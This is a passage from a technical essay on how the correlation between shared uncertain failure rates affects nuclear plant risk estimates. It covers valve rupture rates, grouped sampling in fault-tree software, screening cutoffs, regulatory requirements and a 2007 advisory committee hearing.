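| 10 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 20% |
| 30 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ | factor of 3.3 |

So a sevenfold increase in the frequency of two ruptures raises the accident frequency by 20%. With an error factor of 30, the double rupture becomes more frequent than the other sequence, and the accident frequency is no longer close to Rubin's target of 10⁻⁷ per year for each connection between the high- and low-pressure systems.

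The correlation has more effect on lines with three check valves than on lines with two. With tests every two years, Rubin's frequency is 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ for two valves and 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ for three, so the third valve appears to make the accident 64 times less likely. The most likely sequence for three valves is two leaks and a rupture, so its frequency includes the square of the leak rate. *Interfacing Systems LOCA at PWRs* (Bozoki and Kohut, 1987) estimates an error factor of about 10 for the frequency of one kind of leak past check valves, based on recorded events. If Rubin's leak and rupture rates both have that error factor, the corrected frequencies are about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ for two valves and 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ for three, and the third valve makes the accident only about 11 times less likely. An engineer who used the uncorrected figures to decide whether to pay for a third valve or test two valves more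 often would overestimate the third valve's benefit.

### How uncertain are rupture rates?

Rupture rates are hard to estimate because there are so few ruptures. Galyean and Gertman, in *Assessment of ISLOCA Risk*, a 1992 study for the NRC, found no report of a catastrophic failure in a check valve that had been properly closed, leak-tight and held shut by a large pressure difference. Records of lesser failures were often vague or incomplete about the size of the leak. An analyst must therefore extrapolate the rupture rate from minor leaks or from valves in other kinds of service.

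The NRC's study of five plants used a panel of five experts. They considered two independent ruptures, as well as one valve rupturing after the other had either failed to reclose or failed unnoticed during operation. They also allowed for common causes. For one connection at Surry, their distribution had a 5th percentile of 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per year, a median of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and a 95th percentile of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The mean was 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, or 24 times the median. The NRC attributed the wide spread to a lack of directly applicable data.

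The 95th percentile is about 106 times the median. Squaring a single lognormal rate with an error factor of 10 would give a ratio of 100, because squaring the rate also squares its error factor. Multiplying two independent draws from that distribution would give an error factor of only about 26. The panel's result combines several sequences, so this comparison does not show how the experts reasoned, but it does suggest that an error factor of 10 is not too large for a single valve.

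An error factor of 30 is harder to defend once the valves have some operating experience. Suppose that valves of the illustrative type, with a mean of 10⁻⁴ ruptures per year and an error factor of 30, run for a combined 1,000 years without a rupture. Updating with Bayes' theorem lowers the mean for one valve by about half, to 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The mean for two ruptures falls by a factor of about 40, from 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, because a record without ruptures reduces the probability of the highest rates most. The ratio of the true mean to the point estimate drops from 72 to about 8. If the analyst had started with a gamma distribution with a shape of 0.5, the ratio would have been 3 before and after the update.

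Galyean and Gertman suspected that the calculated contribution from ruptures came from uncertain data, since operating experience did not support it. This is a reasonable objection to the width of the distribution, but it does not justify drawing separate values for the two valves. If the upper tail is implausible, the analyst should shorten it, which reduces both the mean rate and the correction. Separate draws keep the implausible tail for each valve and remove only its effect on the pair.

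Their own analysis put the frequency of a severe interfacing-system LOCA at 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for one plant. Human errors, including those made during valve tests and reactor shutdown, contributed significantly. In *Interfacing System LOCAs at PWRs*, Bozoki, Kohut and Fitzpatrick compared three plants and found frequencies of core damage with containment bypass from about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The frequency of leak testing affected the results most. That range is wider than any plausible correction for two identical valves, so getting the test schedule right matters more than getting the sampling right.

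The case for a large correction also assumes that the two valves almost never rupture from a common cause. In the illustrative pair, the correction adds about 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ at an error factor of 30. If just 0.7% of a valve's ruptures came from a cause that also broke its neighbour, the common-cause term would add the same amount. At an error factor of 10, a share of 0.06% would match the correction. Nobody can measure such a small share for an event with no recorded cases. Bozoki and Kohut included a term for the chance that the second valve fails when the first one's failure suddenly puts it under pressure. They gave common-cause failure no separate term, but noted that it would have the same mathematical form. For two valves with the same failure rate λ, they calculated an average frequency of λ²T + 2λd, where d is the probability that the second valve fails when suddenly put under pressure.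 Only the first term contains the square of an uncertain rate, so the correlation between the valves' failure rates has a large effect only if d is small compared with λT.

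## Fault-tree programs: drawing one value for a whole group of components

The correction for two valves takes one line of algebra, but a model of a whole plant may contain thousands of cut sets, with one type of valve appearing in many of them. Adding a variance to each affected product by hand would be impractical. Fault-tree programs can avoid the error by drawing one value for each group of like components in each trial, as the Reactor Safety Study did in its coupled runs.

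### The algorithm

The calculation has five steps:

1. The analyst finds the basic events whose probabilities rest on the same data and puts them in a correlation group. An event with its own data forms a group of one.
2. The program draws one value for each group from the group's state-of-knowledge distribution.
3. It assigns that value to every basic event in the group.
4. It recalculates every cut set with these values, adds up the cut sets and stores the total.
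5. It returns to step 2 and draws new values for the next trial.

The faulty version differs only in the draw:

```
for each trial:
    for each basic event e:
        p[e] = random draw from the distribution of e
    store the sum over all cut sets of the product of their p[e]
```

The grouped version draws first and assigns afterwards:

```
for each trial:
    for each correlation group g:
        v[g] = random draw from the distribution of g
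    for each basic event e:
        p[e] = v[group of e]
    store the sum over all cut sets of the product of their p[e]
```

Only the first step, sorting basic events into groups, requires judgement. NRC's *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE)*, a 2008 technical reference, gives a procedure that it credits to Ericson and colleagues (1990). The analyst sorts basic events by component type, such as motor-driven pumps, and then by failure mode, so that failing to start and failing to keep running go in different groups. If the probability depends on a length of time, such as 6 hours of running or 720 hours between tests, the analyst also sorts by that time. Pumps of one type go in separate groups if the analyst has estimated their failure rates separately, for example because they belong to different systems.

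A small piping system shows how grouping affects a model with several cut sets. Min Huang's master's thesis, included in Haskin (1995), *Final Report for Subcontract 9-XUO-D1200-1, Task 46*, calculates the example exactly. Two inlet pipes feed two outlet pipes, with a cross-link between the two lines. The plant needs the system twice a year on average, and the system fails if water reaches neither outlet. The mean probability of a blockage is 0.02 for each inlet, 0.01 for each outlet and 0.1 for the cross-link, all with an error factor of 3. The two inlets form one correlation group and the two outlets another.

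| Minimal cut set | Mean failures per year, separate draws | Mean failures per year, grouped draws |
|---|---|---|
| Both inlets | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 12.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Both outlets | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Inlet 1, the outlet opposite, cross-link | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Inlet 2, the outlet opposite, cross-link | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | 10.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 16.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The total rises by 52%, and its variance rises by a factor of about seven. The last two cut sets keep the same mean because each contains at most one pipe from any group.

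### Latin hypercube sampling and TEMAC

In the 1980s, analysts often used one program to draw the values and another to calculate the cut sets. *Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bohn, Wheeler and Parry, 1988) recommended such a pair for a study of the LaSalle nuclear plant in Illinois. The program that drew the values used Latin hypercube sampling. For a sample of 500, this method divides each input's distribution into 500 intervals of equal probability, draws one value from each interval, and combines the values of different inputs at random. It therefore always draws five values from the top 1% of a distribution, whereas simple Monte Carlo sampling might draw none.

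The result is a table with one row per trial and one column per basic event. The second program, the Top Event Matrix Analysis Code (TEMAC), read this table and calculated the sum of the cut sets for each row. The analyst therefore had to specify the correlation in the first program, so that identical components had identical columns. That program also accepted partial correlation, but Bohn and colleagues recommended full correlation for components of the same type and failure mode.

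TEMAC's capacity was small by later standards. RSICC, a software library at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists the program's limits as 4,000 cut sets, 500 events and 500 values per sample. For a large fault tree, analysts therefore had to discard nearly all the cut sets before calculating the uncertainty.

Although correlated sampling was available, analysts at Los Alamos National Laboratory treated every failure rate as independent when they ranked groups of failures by importance in their assessment of the K Production Reactor in South Carolina. Huang's thesis then extended TEMAC to handle rates that are equal but uncertain.

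### SAPHIRE's correlation classes

The NRC's own program began as the Integrated Reliability and Risk Analysis System (IRRAS), first released in 1987 to show that a personal computer could handle risk assessments. The *SAPHIRE Technical Reference Manual* (Russell, Atwood and colleagues, 1993) describes correlation classes in IRRAS 4.0. SAPHIRE was then a suite of four programs that included IRRAS, and in 1997 it became the name of a single Windows program. SAPHIRE 8, released in 2010, uses the same grouped sampling.

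A correlation class is a short code that the user enters in a basic event's record. If two pump failures have the same code, SAPHIRE uses one sampled value for both. *SAPHIRE Basics*, a training course for version 7 by Smith, Knudsen and colleagues (2009), describes two defaults. A new basic event has no distribution, so its probability stays fixed in every trial. If the user adds a distribution but leaves the correlation class blank, the program treats the event as sharing no data with any other and samples its value separately. For two identical valves, either default gives a mean probability that both fail of E(X)² instead of E(X²).

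The user therefore has to enter a distribution and a matching code for every event in the group. A typing mistake in one code puts that event in a class of its own, and the calculation still runs normally. Version 7 allowed codes of up to four characters. Version 8 allows 24, so the codes can be more readable. Both versions also have templates, which let many basic events take their data from one record, so there are fewer entries to mismatch.

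SAPHIRE checks for some other mistakes. It prints a warning if a distribution gives more than a 0.05% chance of a probability above 1, and it excludes values above 1 from the sampling. But the warning would not appear for the isolation valves with a mean rupture probability of 10⁻⁴ and an error factor of 30, because their distribution has only about a one in 50 million chance of exceeding 1. Those values still noticeably raise the calculated E(X²).

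### Sampling rates or events in RiskSpectrum

RiskSpectrum, a commercial fault-tree program, can sample either events or parameters. Event sampling draws a probability for each basic event, and Deng notes that it leaves out the correlation. Parameter sampling draws a value for the underlying quantity, such as a pump's failure rate, and uses it to calculate the probability of every event that depends on it. A user who has linked all the pumps to one failure rate can still get the uncorrected mean by selecting event sampling.

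Sampling the rate also handles a case that the sorting procedure for correlation classes misses. Suppose one pump must run for 6 hours and another of the same type for 24. Their failure probabilities differ, so the procedure puts them in different classes and the program draws separate values, even though both probabilities depend on the same uncertain rate λ. The probability that both fail is about 6λ × 24λ, so its mean is 144E(λ²), but separate draws give 144E(λ)². With the distribution from Deng's pump example, this is too low by a factor of three, the same as for two pumps with equal running times.

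Newer software does not always make the grouping automatic either. OpenPRA, an open-source project, has published a data format for risk models. Its *Technical Elements Documentation* describes a field for recording whether the analyst considered the state-of-knowledge correlation, with optional entries for the method, the correlated parameters and the reason for any omission. One listed method is to give several inputs the same random seed, the number that starts a random sequence, so that inputs with identical distributions get identical values. The field lets a reviewer see an omission, but it does not perform the calculation.

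### Importing cut sets without their groups

A program that imports a model from SAPHIRE also needs the model's correlation groups. *Advancing Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Critical Systems Using Python and Time Simulations* (Paulos, Tirone and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that imports cut sets and uncertainty data from SAPHIRE 8 and simulates when components fail. The developers built it for long missions, where they consider conventional results unrealistically high. The tool's algorithm draws a failure time for each basic event and has no step for correlation classes.

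The test case is a spacecraft thruster with four valves whose failure rates all have the same distribution. The results match a calculation that draws a separate rate for each event and takes one divided by that rate as the failure time. With a mean rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, this calculation gives a 6.3% chance of system failure within three years. Paulos and colleagues report 6.1% from their spreadsheet version.

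Using one divided by a sampled rate as a valve's failure time replaces chance with the analyst's uncertainty about the rate. To simulate failure times, a program should draw one rate for all valves of a type and then a separate random failure time for each valve at that rate. For two valves with a mean rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the same shape of distribution, this gives a 6.5% chance that both fail within three years. Drawing a separate rate for each valve, but still drawing random failure times, lowers the figure to 4.8%. Dividing one by each separate rate instead lowers it to about 0.002%, so most of the drop from 6.5% comes from leaving out chance, not from the missing correlation.

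### Cut sets that vanish before the sampling

Even a correctly grouped simulation can use only the cut sets that the program has kept. To limit their number, a program discards those with a probability or frequency below a cutoff. Russell and colleagues explain that IRRAS did this while it was still generating the cut sets. The calculation for each cut set uses the means of its basic events, so the program compares the cutoff with the point estimate. A cut set of several identical components can have a point estimate below the cutoff and a true mean above it.

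Suppose an accident starts with an event that happens once in 200 years, and the core is damaged if three valves of one type then fail to open. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.001 with an error factor of 5, and the cutoff is 10⁻¹¹ per year. The point estimate is

0.005 × 0.001³ = 5 × 10⁻¹² per year

which is half the cutoff, so the program discards the cut set. For three components with this error factor, the true mean is about 18 times the point estimate, or 8.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per year. The cut set should have stayed in the model, but no number of Monte Carlo trials can bring it back.

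Bohn and colleagues warned about this problem in 1988, particularly for cut sets with more than two components from one group and for very uncertain failure rates. They suggested a second screening in which the program replaces aⁿ, the product of n like components, with a. Any cut set that passes goes into the uncertainty calculation in its original form. In the example, the second screening uses

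0.005 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year

and keeps the cut set. The method is safe because E(X³) cannot exceed E(X), so the replacement never understates the true mean.

But in a large model, this screening would keep a great many negligible cut sets. In the example, it overstates the true mean by a factor of more than 50,000. A more precise screening would use E(X³) itself, which a program can calculate from the distribution before it generates any cut sets. Bohn and colleagues also advised analysts to examine the cut sets closest to the cutoff. If those contain several components of one type, similar cut sets have probably fallen just below the cutoff.

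One lost cut set of 8.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per year is negligible compared with a typical core damage frequency of a few times 10⁻⁵. Ten thousand of them would add 8.8 × 10⁻⁷, or about 2% of the American average. An analyst might check the cutoff by adding up the point estimates of the discarded cut sets, get only 5 × 10⁻⁸, and conclude that the loss did not matter. A common-cause event for the same three valves would usually stay above the cutoff and contribute more than the lost cut set, so the loss matters mainly when the model has no such event for the valves.

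### How many trials are enough?

A simulation with too few trials can also miss much of the correction. Deng calculated how many trials are necessary for the 90% confidence interval around an estimated mean to be no wider than a fraction q of that mean:

n ≥ 4z²s² / (q²m²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the results, and z is 1.645. For an interval 2% wide, or about 1% on either side of the estimate, Deng gives the following numbers for a single lognormal quantity:

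| Error factor | Trials for the mean | Trials for the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16,500 | 54,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 | 237,000 |

The number of trials needed depends on the error factor, not on the mean, so a lower risk does not by itself require more trials. The 25,000 trials that EPRI recommends would give an interval about 5% wide at an error factor of 10.

Simulating two identical valves takes far more trials when their failure probability is lognormal with an error factor of 10, because the square of that probability has an error factor of 100. By the same formula, an interval 2% wide would take about 69 million trials with one shared draw, compared with 1.3 million with separate draws. An interval 20% wide would take about 690,000 trials with a shared draw. With only 5,000 trials, the standard error would be about 70% of the mean, so the simulation could easily miss most of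 a sevenfold correction or greatly exaggerate it.

The increase is much smaller if the distribution has a shorter tail. For Deng's pair of pumps, with a gamma distribution, a shared draw needs about 290,000 trials for the 2% interval, and separate draws need about 220,000. Deng reports a larger increase, a factor of 2.67, but the published variance for separate draws is half what the paper's own formula gives. With the formula's value, the factor is 1.33.

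Deng also argues that estimating a plant's total core damage frequency takes fewer trials than estimating the frequency of one dominant cut set, because random errors in different cut sets partly cancel. This argument depends on the cut sets varying independently. In a grouped simulation, a high draw for one type of valve raises the frequency of every cut set that contains a valve of that type, so the errors cancel less.

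Latin hypercube sampling can reduce the number of trials. In an NRC comparison, 50 Latin hypercube trials were about as accurate as 200 simple Monte Carlo trials. But that test was an easy case, because it added two failure probabilities with symmetric distributions. For two valves that share a lognormal failure probability with an error factor of 10, about 47% of E(X²) comes from the top 1/500 of the distribution. A Latin hypercube sample of 500, the most that TEMAC accepted, would draw only one random value from that part.

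An analyst who knows the distributions can calculate the mean without sampling. Huang's version of TEMAC replaced each repeated factor in a cut set with the matching average, such as E(X²) for two inlets, and added up the cut sets. This gives the exact mean of the sum, and the same approach gives its variance. The analyst can use the exact mean to check a simulated one, but finding the 5th and 95th percentiles still generally requires simulation.

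## Whole-plant risk estimates: how much the correction changes and when it is required

Once a plant model has its correlation groups, an analyst can run it with grouped draws and compare the resulting core damage frequency with the point estimate. In 2008 EPRI reported that the correlation had raised core damage frequency by less than 10% in several sample plant models. For a plant at the American average of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the increase would be less than 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, leaving the plant well below the objective of 10⁻⁴.

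The correction is a factor of 2.7 for two valves but only a few per cent for a whole plant, because most of a plant's risk comes from cut sets in which no uncertain rate appears twice. A cut set might combine a loss of outside power, one failed generator and an operator's mistake, each of which analysts estimate from different evidence. Plants have also been collecting separate data for valves or pumps in particular systems, which splits large correlation groups into smaller ones. The survey covered only a handful of sample models, so it indicates the usual size of the correction but not how large it might be in an unusual plant.

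### When the total changes by less than 10%

EPRI also gave limits for judging a particular model. The correction stays under 10% if cut sets with two correlated components contribute less than about 18% of the total at an error factor of 3. The limit falls to about 8% at an error factor of 5 and about 2% at an error factor of 10.

A short calculation gives nearly the same limits. Let p be the share of the point-estimate total that comes from cut sets with like components, and let R be the ratio of the true mean to the point estimate for those cut sets. The correction multiplies the total by

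(1 − p) + pR = 1 + p(R − 1)

The increase is therefore p(R − 1), and it reaches 10% when

p = 0.1 / (R − 1)

For two components with an error factor of 3, the lognormal ratio is 1.56, so the limit is 0.1/0.56, or about 18%. The table compares EPRI's limits with those from this formula.

| Error factor | Two components: EPRI | Two components: formula | Three components: EPRI | Three components: formula |
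|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 17.8% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 8% | 6.2% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 2% | 1.6% | much less than 1% | 0.03% |

EPRI's limits agree well with the formula at an error factor of 3 but are somewhat too generous for wider distributions. The formula gives an increase of 13% if pairs with an error factor of 5 contribute 8% of the total, and 17% if sets of three contribute 1%. EPRI based its limits on numerical experiments, and running too few trials would produce an error in this direction. Rounding may also explain some of the difference.

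Each limit applies to only one kind of cut set. If pairs and sets of three are both exactly at the formula's limits, each adds 10% and the total rises by 20%. A cut set can also contain two different pairs, such as two valves and two pumps. If both types have an error factor of 5, the ratio for that cut set is 2.6 × 2.6, or 6.8, and the limit falls to 1.7%. To use the limits on a real model, an analyst therefore has to sort the cut sets by how many like components they contain. EPRI conceded that this would be difficult on a large scale and offered simpler guidelines instead.

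### Why a proposed change can be affected more than the total

Regulators often need to know how much a change at a plant would raise its risk. For example, an owner who wants to test some valves less often must estimate the increase in core damage frequency. If the increase is below 10⁻⁶ per year, the plant's existing core damage frequency hardly matters under the NRC's guidelines, according to the transcript of an advisory committee hearing, NRC's *ACRS Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment Meeting* (2007).

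Suppose a type of accident occurs once every five years and damages the core if two valves of the same type both fail to open. The valves belong to different systems, and the model has no common-cause event that covers both. The staff test them every 720 hours, and each has a mean failure probability of 0.001 with an error factor of 5. The owner proposes to test them every 1,440 hours, which would double each valve's failure probability and quadruple the probability that both fail.

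| Contribution of the two valves, per year | Point estimate | With one shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| Test every 720 hours | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Test every 1,440 hours | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 20.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Increase | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The increase is below 10⁻⁶ using the point estimate but above it using the correct mean. Before the change, the correction for these valves would add only 0.7% to a total of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. An owner who skipped the correction on the basis of that small percentage would reach the wrong conclusion about the test schedule, because the rest of the plant's risk cancels out when the analyst subtracts the old total from the new one.

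Other changes need almost no correction. If the owner takes one of the two valves out of service, the cut set contains only one uncertain failure probability during that time. The increase in risk is then proportional to E(X) − E(X²), and the point estimate overstates it by about 0.2%. But if there are three valves of one type, removing one leaves a pair, and the point estimate understates the increase by a factor of about 2.6.

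For proposed changes, EPRI therefore recommends a new simulation that includes the correlation. EPRI allows the point estimate if none of the cut sets that determine the result contains events with shared data, but warns that checking this may be impractical.

### What the American standard requires

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish the standard for nuclear PRA. Its three capability categories differ in how detailed and realistic the model is and how much it uses the plant's own data. An owner can use a simpler model for some decisions than for others.

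Requirement QU-A3 covers the mean core damage frequency, and QU-E3 covers the uncertainty around it. The table gives both requirements as EPRI and Drouin et al. describe them.

| Category | Mean (QU-A3) | Uncertainty interval (QU-E3) |
|---|---|---|
| I | A point estimate | An estimated range, with reasons |
| II | An estimate that includes the correlation "when significant" | An estimate that includes the correlation |
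| III | A calculation that carries the full distributions through the model and includes the correlation | A Monte Carlo or comparable calculation that includes the correlation |

Equivalent requirements apply to the large early release frequency, which is how often accidents are expected to release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can be protected. The Category II requirement for the mean, then numbered QU-A2b, had nearly the same wording at the 2007 hearing. Drouin and colleagues base their 2017 guidance, NUREG-1855, on the 2009 edition of the standard.

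That guidance is stricter than the table suggests. In every category, the analyst must find out whether the correlation is important in the significant accident sequences or cut sets. If it is, even a Category I model must meet the Category II requirements, and the analyst must carry the distributions through the model with the correlation included.

Categories II and III otherwise differ only in how much of the model the simulation covers. Category III includes every input, while Category II includes only significant contributors. A cut set is significant if it is among the largest that together supply 95% of the core damage frequency, or if it supplies more than 1% by itself. Drouin and colleagues accept that a Category II mean may therefore leave out about 5% of the total.

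This allowance is reasonable for ordinary cut sets but riskier for those with several like components. Ranking cut sets by their point estimates can wrongly exclude these, just as a cutoff can. In the extreme case where the excluded 5% consists entirely of sets of three like components with an error factor of 5, their true means would add up to 88% of the original total, and the analyst would have left out nearly half of the plant's actual mean risk.

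Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's guide to using PRA for changes to a plant's licence, also lets the owner skip the full calculation after showing that "the bulk of the contributing scenarios" (as quoted by EPRI) do not involve several events with the same parameter. This test can be too weak. Even if 90% of the total comes from cut sets without shared parameters, and the other 10% comes from pairs that share a failure rate, the correction would raise the total by 16% for an error factor of 5 and by 61% for an error factor of 10.

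Showing that the correlation is unimportant can take as much work as including it. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer that analysts include the correlation, but they make allowances for older models whose builders never set up the groups. EPRI's fallback for such models is to use the percentage difference calculated for a similar plant, though EPRI does not recommend this because deciding whether two plants are similar enough is subjective. Two plants can have the same pumps and valves but test them on different schedules, which changes how much each cut set contributes.

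### The 2007 hearing on shortcuts

The case for shortcuts was challenged in December 2007, when EPRI and the NRC staff presented draft guidance to a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert body that advises the NRC. George Apostolakis, who had described the error with Kaplan in 1981, chaired the meeting.

Apostolakis asked why EPRI was discussing when to use point estimates, since "the codes do it routinely" and analysts could press a button to get the propagated mean. The NRC's input tables for SAPHIRE support this point because they include correlation classes that make the program apply the correlation. Apostolakis also complained that every application the committee saw used point values.

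Doug True, a contractor for EPRI, agreed that the programs could calculate the mean for a basic plant model. The difficulty was that analysts then used the model to plan maintenance and rank equipment by importance, and these calculations started from point estimates. One common ranking, risk achievement worth, is the factor by which the core damage frequency rises if a given component or action is certain to fail. John Stetkar, a member of the committee, said that no existing program calculated it from propagated means. The programs set one event to "failed", calculated a new point estimate and divided it by the old one.

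The effect on such a ranking can be large. Suppose an operator action backs up a pair of identical pumps, and the total of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year rises by 3 × 10⁻⁵ if the action is assumed to fail. Its risk achievement worth is about 1.6. If the pumps' failure probability has an error factor of 5, the correct increase is about 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the worth is about 2.6. Under a common rule, anything above 2 is significant, so the correction would move the operator action into the significant group, even though the action's own failure probability does not depend on the pumps' data. According to True, such thresholds were low enough that small numerical errors did not matter, which is reasonable for an error of 10% but not for one of this size.

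#### Cut sets that the analyst does not examine

The draft allowed a point estimate in three situations:

- a small group of cut sets determined the result, and none of their events shared data;
- the result came from many cut sets with diverse causes;
- a simulation with more than 10,000 trials gave a mean within 20% of the point estimate.

Stetkar objected that an analyst could satisfy either of the first two conditions by examining only the largest cut sets. These might supply 90% of the total and contain no identical components, while the correlation multiplied the other 10% by 30. The true total would then be 3.9 times the point estimate, though Stetkar called this a pathological case.

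True replied that the analyst was supposed to examine all the cut sets in the file, not just the first few pages. Models typically kept tens of thousands of cut sets, down to about five orders of magnitude below the total, so True did not expect the pathological case to cause trouble. Examining them all makes a large hidden contribution unlikely in an existing plant, but it also removes much of the reason for using the shortcut, because reading tens of thousands of cut sets to avoid a simulation saves no work, especially if the program can already run the simulation.

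EPRI's final report dropped both the condition about diverse causes and the 20% test. For a basic plant model, it recommends running the simulation with enough trials for the mean to settle and recording the percentage difference from the point estimate. These changes bring the report closer to Apostolakis's position, although it keeps the option of borrowing a result from a similar plant. Ken Canavan of EPRI had told the committee that this option dated from about 2002, when many owners did not yet carry uncertainties through their models, and that EPRI was moving away from it.

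#### Does modelling common causes solve the problem?

The sharpest disagreement was about common-cause failure. Canavan listed common-cause modelling among the factors that reduce the correlation's effect. Stetkar objected that this confused two problems, because the uncertainty about the shared failure rate would remain even if an analyst could model every physical cause individually and needed no common-cause term.

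Canavan answered that the point was only numerical, since the same correction is a smaller fraction of a larger total, as it was for Deng's pumps.

Analysts usually include a common-cause term for pumps that fail to start or valves that fail to open. Stetkar's more practical argument was that they did not include one for valves that open or close by themselves, failed batteries or broken pipes, the failures for which the correlation mattered most. A rule that common-cause modelling accounts for the correlation would therefore work for pumps, where the correction is already small, but not for the failures where it is large.

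Canavan promised to make the text clearer and pointed out that the advice was also useful in reverse, because a large correction should prompt the analyst to check whether the model has left out a common-cause event. This check is sensible, since a missing event may matter more than the correction. But EPRI's final report still states that common-cause treatment in many cases "mirrors" the correlation effect, which could cause the confusion that Stetkar had complained about. Drouin and colleagues are clearer and require both common-cause treatment and the correlation correction.

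#### New reactor designs

Stetkar was more worried about new reactors than existing ones. Some new designs rely on passive systems, which use forces such as gravity instead of pumps, and their calculated core damage frequencies can be as low as 10⁻⁷ per year. Cut sets that would be negligible in other plants could make up a large share of such a small total. Drouin and colleagues add that new designs have more uncertain failure rates because they have little operating history, and that wrongly discarded cut sets may matter more in these designs.

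Stetkar's example was a system that works if any one of eight valves opens. If each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.001, the point estimate of the probability that all eight fail is 10⁻²⁴. If the valves share one uncertain failure probability, with a lognormal distribution and an error factor of 3, the true mean is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. The correction raises the estimate by a factor of more than 200,000, but the result is still negligible.

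With an error factor of 10, however, the mean is about 9 × 10⁻⁹ even after the analyst cuts the distribution off at 1, and more than 90% of it comes from failure probabilities above one half. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from the small chance that this type of valve does not work at all. Ordinary failure statistics provide almost no information about that chance, so an engineer would learn more from testing the valve under accident conditions than from refining the distribution. Apostolakis said at the hearing that, for passive systems, the uncertain quantities shared between redundant parts may be physical ones, such as how fast heat passes through a surface, rather than component failure rates.

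### Where reviewers asked for the correction

The correction for whole plants was small, and the main exception was accidents in which reactor water escapes through isolation valves into low-pressure pipes. Stetkar told the subcommittee that including the correlation could lead an analyst to very different conclusions about these accidents. True replied that peer reviewers, who check plant models against the standard, had already raised the problem. True believed that every plant had since calculated the frequency of these accidents separately, with the correlation included, and put the corrected mean back into its model. The NRC transcript gives no figures for these corrections.

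An example shows why reviewers would care about this accident even if it barely affected the core damage frequency. Suppose the contribution from double valve ruptures has a point estimate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per year, and the rupture probability has an error factor of 10.

| Frequency per year | Before correction | After correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double valve ruptures | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ | factor of 7.1 |
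| Core damage | 4.70 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.76 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3% |
| Large early release | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 30% |

These accidents bypass the containment, so they can make up a much larger share of early releases than of core damage. A reviewer who looked only at core damage frequency would conclude that the correction was unnecessary.

When the analyst puts the corrected mean back into the model, the double rupture becomes a single event with the right mean, so even a later point estimate includes the correction. This partly solves the problem with importance rankings that True described. But the analyst has to recalculate the mean whenever a proposed change affects the valves, such as a longer interval between leak tests. The event also needs its own distribution, or the plant's uncertainty range will still be too narrow.

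### Sites with several identical reactors

A site with two reactors of the same design has more equipment of each type, and analysts may use one set of data for both reactors. As with two valves in series, using one draw for both reactors instead of a separate draw for each does not change the mean number of core damage accidents at the site, but it doubles the variance.

The correction does change the mean for accidents at both reactors. If the two reactors share all the uncertainty in the NRC's illustrative distribution, which has a mean of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year and an error factor of 10, the probability that both suffer unrelated core damage accidents in the same year is about 5.0 × 10⁻⁹. Squaring the mean gives 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. But a single event such as an earthquake can damage both reactors. If 1% of core damage accidents at one reactor also damaged the other, they would contribute 2.7 ×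 10⁻⁷ per year, more than 50 times as much as the unrelated accidents.

Site studies therefore concentrate on physical links between the units. In an NRC study of a site with two pressurised water reactors, analysts reviewed the cut sets of the single-reactor models to help assign coupling factors. These factors represent links such as common-cause failures across both units and the effects of one earthquake on similar equipment. They do not by themselves account for shared data, for the same reason that a common-cause term does not within one reactor.

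Shared data can matter when one event challenges both reactors and each depends on the same type of equipment. Suppose a storm cuts off outside power to the site, and each reactor has two diesel generators with the failure data from Deng's example. An analyst who correctly uses one shared draw for each pair gets a probability of 5.32 × 10⁻⁴ that a given reactor loses both generators. Squaring this gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the loss of all four. But if the generators at both reactors share one failure rate, the correct mean, excluding common-cause failures, is about 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, or 3.2 times as high. Each reactor's own calculation is right, but combining them correctly requires a model that puts all four generators in one correlation group.

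## Components that are alike but not identical: the dispute over how much correlation to assume

A correlation group gives every component of one type the same failure rate in each trial, but real components are rarely that similar. Two valves of the same model may differ in age, wear and maintenance, so that one sticks more often than the other. Wilson and Hunt (2000), in *Problems with correlated data*, argued that the standard correction goes too far for this reason. In their view, treating the data as uncorrelated is more realistic, and even then the answer is conservative, meaning it tends to overestimate the failure frequency. If they are right, analysts should go back to drawing a separate value for each valve.

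Part of the dispute is over what "correlated" means. Wilson and Hunt call data "correlated" if two components take their failure rates from the same distribution, and they distinguish this from ordinary statistical correlation, such as that between age and education. The distinction is useful because a common distribution does not by itself determine how a program should sample. The distribution can describe either a single unknown failure rate or a population of components whose rates differ.

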